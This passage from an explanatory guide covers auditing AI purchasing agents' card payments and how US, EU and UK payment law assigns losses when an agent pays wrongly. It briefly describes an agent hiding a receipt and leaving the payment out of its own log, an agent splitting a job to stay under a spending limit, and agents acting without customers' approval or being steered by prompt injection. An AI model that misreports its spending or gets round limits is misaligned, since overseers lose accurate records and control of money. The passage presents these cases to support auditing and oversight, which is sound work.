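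Hawkins acknowledges that no list of this kind can reveal a payment that was never entered in it, because the omission leaves no gap. To find such a payment, an auditor needs records from the payment system itself.

### Finding a missing $45

Suppose the card issuer's ledger of settled payments for May lists 41 payments by the purchasing agent, totalling $955, but the firm's archive contains only 40 receipts, totalling $910.

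| Purchase | Receipts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Translations at $120 | 6 | $720 |
| Prepaid blocks of 100 data lookups at $5 | 33 | $165 |
| Glossary at $25 | 1 | $25 |
| All receipts | 40 | $910 |

The auditor has to match the payments one by one, because different errors could produce the same totals. The firm could be missing one $45 receipt, or it could have lost a $25 receipt while the translator charged $140 for a $120 job.

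First, the auditor gets the ledger directly from the card issuer, since an agent that hid a receipt could also leave the payment out of its own log. The auditor then looks for exactly one receipt with each ledger line's payment reference and compares the amount and currency. The reference is needed because two $120 translations bought on the same day have the same date and price. If the ledger names the recipient, the auditor compares that too.

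For each matched payment, the auditor then traces the receipt to its closed mandates, the signed order and the delivered file. In this example, all 40 receipts match and have complete documents. The only ledger line without a matching receipt is a $45 payment to payee C on 23 May.

The auditor now works backwards from the ledger. The credential provider supplies a closed payment mandate for $45, signed by the purchasing agent and within every limit. The mandate contains an order hash, and payee C produces the matching order, which is for a glossary update. But the firm has no record of receiving a file, and no evaluator accepted one. The work apparently never arrived, so the firm can ask payee C to deliver it or refund the $45.

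Other findings would lead elsewhere:

| Documents found for the $45 | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, order and delivered file | Only the receipt is missing | Ask the credential provider or the processor for a copy |
| Mandate and order, but no file | The firm paid for undelivered work | Ask for delivery or a refund |
| Mandate, but no order | Neither the agent nor the payee kept the order, or one is hiding it | Ask the payee for an order with the matching hash |
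| No mandate | Someone used the card outside the agent's controls, or the issuer charged a fee | Query the charge with the card issuer |

Checking signatures would not have found this payment, because all 40 signatures in the archive are valid and the 41st receipt is missing. In Dogru's format, each receipt includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting a receipt from the middle breaks the chain. But if nobody issued a receipt for the $45, the other 40 still form an unbroken chain.

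The mistake could also put the agent over budget. Software that adds up receipts would calculate that the agent had $90 left for May, when it had only $45. It could then approve an $80 purchase, taking the month's total to $1,035.

Cedulon automates this comparison between receipts and a signed extract from the payment system. It reports payments without receipts, receipts without payments, and amounts that differ. Its result counts as unconditional only if the auditor has obtained the payment system's key independently and stated which period the extract must cover. Without a stated period, an extract covering one quiet hour would pass the same check as one covering the whole month.

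The design is less suited to translations because its signed offer must include a hash of the exact file the seller will deliver. That works for an existing dataset but not for a translation that hasn't been written yet. The firm could use Cedulon without the offer, but would then have to keep the order and delivery records itself. Cedulon is a proposal to the IETF, not a standard, and its sole author, Dogru, was still revising it in September 2026.

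A card payment approved on 30 May may settle on 2 June, so its receipt belongs to May and its ledger line to June. The auditor should keep unmatched receipts from the last few days of May open until the June ledger arrives. Cedulon has a similar allowance, but its default is five minutes, which suits clock differences between computers better than delays in card settlement.

### Duplicates, split purchases and payments after cancellation

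A payment can have a genuine receipt and still be wrong, so the auditor needs to compare payments with each other. The simplest test is to look for a payment reference that appears twice. If the ledger has two $120 lines with the same reference but the archive has only one $120 receipt, $120 is unexplained.

Two genuine payments for one job are harder to find. If the agent retried a payment under a new request number, each attempt would have its own order, mandate and receipt. To find them, the auditor groups payments by task number and by the hash of the document the firm wanted translated. If two of May's six translations match on both, that suggests the firm paid an extra $120.

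To find split purchases, the auditor needs to group payments in a similar way. Suppose the agent sent a 2,000-word document to the translator as two jobs of $120, so neither exceeded the $200 limit. The auditor adds up payments to the same payee for the same task, or within a few days of each other, and compares each sum with the limit. This pair comes to $240, so the auditor should ask about it, although the agent may have had a good reason to split the document. The auditor should also look for several payments just below the amount that requires a person's approval.

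For payments after cancellation, the auditor compares the time of cancellation with the time of approval, not of settlement. Suppose the firm cancelled May's mandate at 10:00 on 28 May:

- If the credential provider approved a payment at 9:58 and it settled the next day, the cancellation came too late to stop it.
- An approval at 10:14 may be within the rules if the provider was still using a recent copy of the mandate's status.
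- An approval at 11:30 means that the cancellation didn't work.

The auditor should take the approval time from the credential provider's records. The agent sets the time on its own closed mandate, so a thief with the agent's key could sign a mandate at 11:30 and date it 9:55.

The firm can test the audit by removing one receipt from a copy of the archive, duplicating another, and checking whether the auditor finds both changes.

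### Why the agent chose this purchase

Even a complete receipt doesn't show why the agent bought something. If the agent chose the $190 premium translation over the $120 standard one, the receipt is the same whether the team needed the premium service or the seller's listing misled the agent. The agent can write an explanation, but a language model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong, and signing it doesn't make it more accurate.

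The firm gets better evidence by saving the information the agent had when it chose: the employee's request, the spend intent and the seller's listing. An auditor can then see that a cheaper service met the request, even if nobody can establish exactly why the agent didn't choose it.

Hardware attestation doesn't explain the choice either. An entry in Hawkins's proposed log would show only that a permission existed, not that anyone checked a particular payment against it.

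### Keeping enough to audit without keeping everything

Detailed receipts make audits easier but expose more of the firm's business. They can reveal its suppliers, its prices and the subjects of its documents. An employee's name in a spend intent adds personal information. Even an x402 receipt without the transaction hash includes the buyer's wallet address, so two sellers who compare receipts can tell that they share a customer.

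Selective disclosure solves part of this problem, because it can hide details from auditors as well as sellers. For example, AP2 lets the firm hide the signed order in a closed checkout mandate while leaving the order's hash visible. An auditor can then confirm that the payment and the purchase have the same order hash without learning what was ordered.

An auditor who never sees any orders can't tell whether they were sensible, though. As a compromise, the firm could first hand over the hashes of all 41 orders and then let the auditor choose ten to open. The firm couldn't then replace an embarrassing order, because the new one would have a different hash. If one of the 41 orders is improper, a random sample of ten has about a 24% chance of including it, so the auditor should also open the largest and most unusual orders.

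Public logs need more care because nobody can delete an entry without breaking the log. The firm should publish hashes instead of documents, and add a long random value to each document before hashing so that outsiders can't guess the contents. Even then, the number and timing of entries show how often the agent buys. Hawkins also warns that outsiders can link payments made with the same key, and suggests changing keys where this matters.

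If an employee asks the firm to delete their name, the firm can erase the name and the random value and leave the hash in place. A regulator might still treat the hash as personal data, so it is safer to keep names out of the log. The spend intent can use a staff number instead, with the list linking numbers to names in a separate file that the firm can delete.

Deletion can also damage the evidence. If the firm deletes the signed order from a closed checkout mandate, the mandate's signature still verifies, but the auditor can no longer recompute the order's hash or match the mandate to its checkout receipt. The firm should decide in advance how long to keep each item. It could keep mandates, orders, receipts and public keys for as long as its accounting records, and delete the source document and the translation once the time for disputes has passed. The hashes of those files would remain,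 so if the translator later supplied a copy, the firm could check whether it matched the original.

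## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Good records can show how a $120 payment went wrong, but they don't recover the money. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong, how the payment was made, and whether the buyer is a business or a consumer.

No US payment law deals specifically with AI agents, so older rules apply. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, covers bank transfers by businesses.

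Suppose the $120 payment goes wrong in one of these ways:

- The agent exceeds its mandate by paying a translator who isn't on the approved list.
- The agent stays within its mandate, but a seller's false claim persuades it to buy a $120 certified translation when a $60 ordinary one would do.
- The agent pays an approved translator who never delivers.
- A thief uses stolen credentials to buy a translation for someone else.

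The table shows who would probably bear the loss in the United States.

| What went wrong | Consumer, debit card or bank transfer | Consumer, credit card | Firm, credit card | Firm, bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate exceeded | Consumer | Consumer | Firm | Firm, unless its bank ignored recorded limits |
| Agent misled | Consumer | Consumer, unless the seller broke the contract | Firm, unless it wins a chargeback | Firm |
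| Nothing delivered | Consumer, unless a chargeback is available | Seller | Seller, if the firm wins a chargeback | Firm |
| Credentials stolen | Bank, above a limit | Card issuer or seller | Card issuer or seller | Firm, if the thief got them from its systems; otherwise the bank |

The "seller" is the business behind the translation agent. Under existing law, an AI agent can't own assets, enter contracts or bear liability in its own name, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). If the firm sends stablecoins to a wallet whose owner it doesn't know, it may have nobody to claim from.

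### Whether handing over a login authorises every payment

Some lawyers argue that a customer who gives an agent their login has authorised any payment it then makes. A law firm's alert on Mondaq calls this "largely settled" between users and banks, for both human and AI helpers. Regulation E supports the claim for human helpers but is less clear about software.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until the consumer tells the bank that this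 person may no longer make transfers.

The commentary doesn't mention software. The regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. But a bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the consumer made the transfer, or that the consumer gave the login to the company behind the agent, which is an organisation. Either argument would leave the consumer with the $120 loss, and one of them will probably succeed if the agent simply exceeded its instructions. Still, US regulators have privately indicated that the law may need clarifying, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

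The claim is clearly too broad after a cancellation or a theft. The exception stops applying once the consumer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, but switching the agent off isn't enough if the bank doesn't know. The exception also doesn't cover a thief who steals the login from the agent's provider, because the consumer never gave the thief permission. The consumer's share of an unauthorised debit card payment can still reach $500 if they report it late, so a slow report could cost them the whole $120.

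Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker steers the agent without ever obtaining its login. Regulation E's commentary on fraud refers to someone who obtained the means of access. Regulation Z's commentary also includes someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, so a credit card customer has a stronger argument that the payment was unauthorised.

Banks are now trying to settle the matter by contract. National Law Review reports that, from 1 January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's terms will provide that a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything it does. It describes Wells Fargo's new terms similarly, but Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says only that the bank "may" treat a tool's requests as the customer's own. US law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under Regulation E, so these terms can't shift a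 loss to the customer when the law clearly places it on the bank, though they could matter more where the law is unclear.

### Personal and company credit cards

A credit card payment counts as authorised more easily, because Regulation Z requires only that the user have actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to think that person may use the card. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* leaves the exact test to state law.

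As with bank accounts, a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable for payments beyond that person's authority until the cardholder notifies the issuer. For unauthorised payments, the cardholder is liable for at most $50, or nothing if a thief used only the card details online, as a thief buying a translation probably would.

These limits also apply to company cards. An issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees may agree on different terms with the company, but the firm in the example has only one card. It is unclear whether ten virtual cards for agents would count as cards for employees.

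A firm can weaken its case against unauthorised charges by paying card bills without checking them. Rogers (2004), writing for a federal appeals court, considered an employee who used a company's American Express card without permission. The court held that the company gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the charges after the statements arrived. An issuer could make the same argument about an agent's purchases, which gives the firm another reason to audit those purchases every month.

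Regulation Z also helps consumers when the seller is at fault. If the $120 translation never arrives and the seller won't resolve the dispute, a consumer may be able to refuse to pay the card issuer. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in the consumer's state or within 100 miles of home, and state law decides where an online purchase took place. Non-delivery can also count as a billing error, which has its own dispute procedure.

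A consumer whose agent was misled has a weaker claim. The right to withhold payment preserves only claims the consumer already has against the seller. If the seller described a $120 translation as certified and it wasn't, the seller broke the contract. If the seller falsely claimed that the document needed certification and delivered a certified translation, the consumer may find it harder to show a breach.

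The right to withhold payment covers only consumer credit, so the firm can't use it. It has to rely on the card network's chargeback rules or claim directly from the seller.

### Bank transfers by a business

A business that pays by bank transfer has less protection. The firm and its bank can agree on a procedure for verifying payment orders, such as checking a digital signature. Under New York's Article 4A, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the firm "whether or not authorized" (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025).

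The firm can still recover the money, but it has to prove that the payment wasn't caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments. Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, it must also rule out anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the security information from a source it controlled. It doesn't matter whether the firm was at fault. If a thief takes the agent's payment key from the firm's server, the firm probably bears the $120 loss even if its security was excellent. If the bank leaked the key, the bank should bear the loss.

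The firm can improve its position by recording its limits in an instruction to the bank about which payment orders the bank may accept. To hold the firm to an unauthorised order, the bank must then show that it followed both the security procedure and that instruction. If the bank pays a fourth translator despite an instruction to pay only three, it can't rely on the security procedure alone. It may still argue that the firm authorised the payment or is bound by it under agency law.

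The bank must receive the instruction in time to act on it, so a mandate held only by the agent and the payee doesn't help here. The firm should send each new list of limits directly to the bank and keep the acknowledgement.

### How card networks pass the loss to the seller

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the issuer usually refunds them first. Network rules then let the issuer recover the money from the seller's bank, and usually from the seller, unless the seller can show proper authorisation and authentication. An article on Mondaq notes that showing this is difficult when the cardholder never personally approved the purchase. A translator could therefore do the work and still lose the $120.

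Sellers also worry that customers who dislike what the agent chose will complain that the work didn't match the order. Large sellers can require the agent's provider by contract to cover such losses, but small sellers rarely have the bargaining power to do so. A seller with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its payment processor.

Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance for agent payments. According to the law firm's alert, Visa requires the company that offers them to register with the network and do three things for each payment:

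- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce limits that match what the user delegated
- keep records of the authorisation and the details of the transaction

For the translation, those records should include the employee's approval, the $200 limit, the three payees, the order and the amount. Mastercard's agent tokens let the issuer see which agent paid. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent format could supply the rest, but using it doesn't guarantee winning a dispute under the network's rules.

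Following the rules should protect a provider from network fines, but a customer can still claim that the provider broke its contract or that the agent exceeded its authority.

### When a signed mandate helps, and whom

A signed mandate is useful evidence for the seller in a dispute over authorisation. If the $120 order fits the limits and the signatures are valid, the buyer will struggle to argue that nobody approved the purchase. The mandate also counts against a buyer whose agent was misled, because a manipulated purchase can pass every check.

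If the agent exceeded its mandate, the document helps the buyer instead. AP2 requires the seller to check the limits on what the agent may buy, so a seller that accepts an order outside those limits looks careless. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds a product for £202, and suggested that sellers would have to decide whether to accept such an order. A prudent seller would refuse, since an extra £2 isn't worth a dispute over the full amount.

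The mandate does little to resolve a dispute over undelivered work, because the seller needs proof of delivery. After a theft, a valid signature can make the buyer's case harder, so the buyer should be able to show when the theft happened and when they cancelled the mandate.

A consumer is more likely than a firm to sign a broad mandate without understanding it. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, imagine a customer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have chosen. If the mandate allows any shoes from any shop for up to $150, it supports the seller even if the customer is unhappy. Wagner and Mushahwar suggest that companies check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs and records of intent. Without that access, the provider could hold the only evidence that the agent misread its instructions.

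### Claiming against the agent's provider

A buyer who can't recover the money from the bank or seller may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The law firm's alert describes this as the main unsettled area, because the payment statutes don't address it. Such claims therefore depend on contracts and general legal principles.

The alert gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every preference the user selected but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, if unstated, condition, while the provider could argue that its agent followed instructions. A court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

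A company can't expect to escape responsibility by blaming its software. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that practitioners often cite a ruling against Air Canada, in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. That case concerned a company's own chatbot talking to a customer, so it is more relevant to a seller's agent than to a buyer's.

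Some providers offer compensation voluntarily. Meta's personal agent, Muse, covers users for up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and some other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. That would cover a $120 mistake if the terms include it. A firm buying an agent for business use should try to negotiate its own terms, including who pays if someone manipulates the agent into making a payment within its limits.

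### Advance consent in the EU and UK

In the EU and UK, strong customer authentication requires a payment provider to verify the payer with at least two independent elements. These can be something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint. The payer must also know the amount and the payee.

That last requirement fits badly with an open mandate. When the employee approves March's limits on the first of the month, they know the $200 maximum and the three possible payees, but not that the agent will pay the translator $120 on the 14th.

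Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes possible solutions. The employee could authenticate once, and the agent could then pay with a token linked to that approval. The firm could also ask its bank to list the three payees as trusted beneficiaries, so payments to them need no further authentication. Neither method automatically satisfies the rules, because a regulator would look at whether the payer had really consented. The exemption for trusted payees also doesn't determine who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

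The answer can determine who loses the $120. If the law required strong authentication and the payment provider didn't ask for it, the payer generally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. Larger businesses can agree to different terms. If the March approval did cover the payment, the firm is complaining about a bad purchase and has to pursue the seller or the agent's provider.

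EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a new regulation and directive for payment services. These will apply only after a transition period, so the firm should plan around the existing authentication rules for now.

The UK position is also unfinished. Lawyers and industry participants at the June 2026 roundtable reported that the Treasury had signalled reforms covering agent payments, and they expected guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority. Some argued that no recognised legal framework exists for delegating payments to an AI agent. Others thought the current rules for payment initiation services could work if the agent's operator had a licence or used a licensed company.

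### When an escrow holder needs a licence

A company that takes the firm's $120 and later passes it to the translator may need a licence as well. Nearly every US state licenses money transmitters, and some, including California, have separate licences for escrow agents. In the EU and UK, such a company may need authorisation as a payment institution.

Exemptions exist, but they often don't suit escrow. Many US states exempt a company that collects money as the seller's agent, if paying the company counts as paying the seller. The firm would then have settled its debt before anyone had checked the translation. The EU and UK exempt some commercial agents who act for only the buyer or only the seller, but an escrow holder usually acts for both.

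When a smart contract holds the money, it may be unclear whether any company counts as holding it. The answer probably depends partly on who controls the contract. The administrator in ERC-8183's sample code can replace the contract that holds everyone's deposits, so a regulator could reasonably treat that administrator as a custodian. If nobody can change the contract or redirect its money, the case for requiring a licence is weaker, but the operator may still need one.

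The firm doesn't need a licence to put its own money into escrow. Before paying, it should ask the escrow holder which licence it has, check the regulator's register, and find out what happens to deposits if the holder becomes insolvent. The CFPB lists escrow accounts among those that Regulation E doesn't cover, though a consumer's transfer from their bank account into escrow may still be covered.

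### Why banks and shops are blocking outside agents

Banks have responded to the risk by restricting agents that log in as customers. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that outside agents were "just too risky" to allow into customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The bank also warned customers that liability could shift to them if they authorise such agents (The Paypers, *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*). Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab also block these agents, while Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's own risk. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share balances and other data through approved read-only connections.

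Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that unvetted agents were already getting into US bank accounts. In many cases, customers had given an agent their password, she told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Some agents also appeared to act without the customer's approval, for example by calling a bank to complain. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected that agents with a user's permission weren't cyberattacks. He favoured read-only access where banks want limits, and urged caution about letting agents move money.

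The security concerns are genuine, because an agent using a customer's password has the customer's full permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. But banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

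These restrictions needn't stop the firm's purchasing agent, because it pays with a limited card credential and doesn't log in to the bank. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would help a bank distinguish the agent from the customer, but the bank would still have to decide which payments to allow.

Shops are making similar choices. Amazon blocked Muse in September because it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Many customers seem to share the concern, since only 35% of consumers in PYMNTS's research would let an agent use their saved payment credentials.

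Consumer-protection proposals go further than blocking. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor interviewed for National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, suggests independent audits, an off switch and protection against agents that favour their provider's interests. The roundtable participants doubted that longer disclosures would help, because people rarely read them, and one suggested requiring agents to act in the consumer's best interests. This duty could give a misled customer a claim even when the mandate allowed the payment.

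Walmart is taking a more permissive approach than Amazon. Cross reports in the trade site Auton AI News that Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" in October 2026 for launch the following month. Customers will be able to set spending limits or require approval before an agent completes a purchase. But a limit at one shop doesn't cap the agent's total spending, just as separate budgets for each payee don't.
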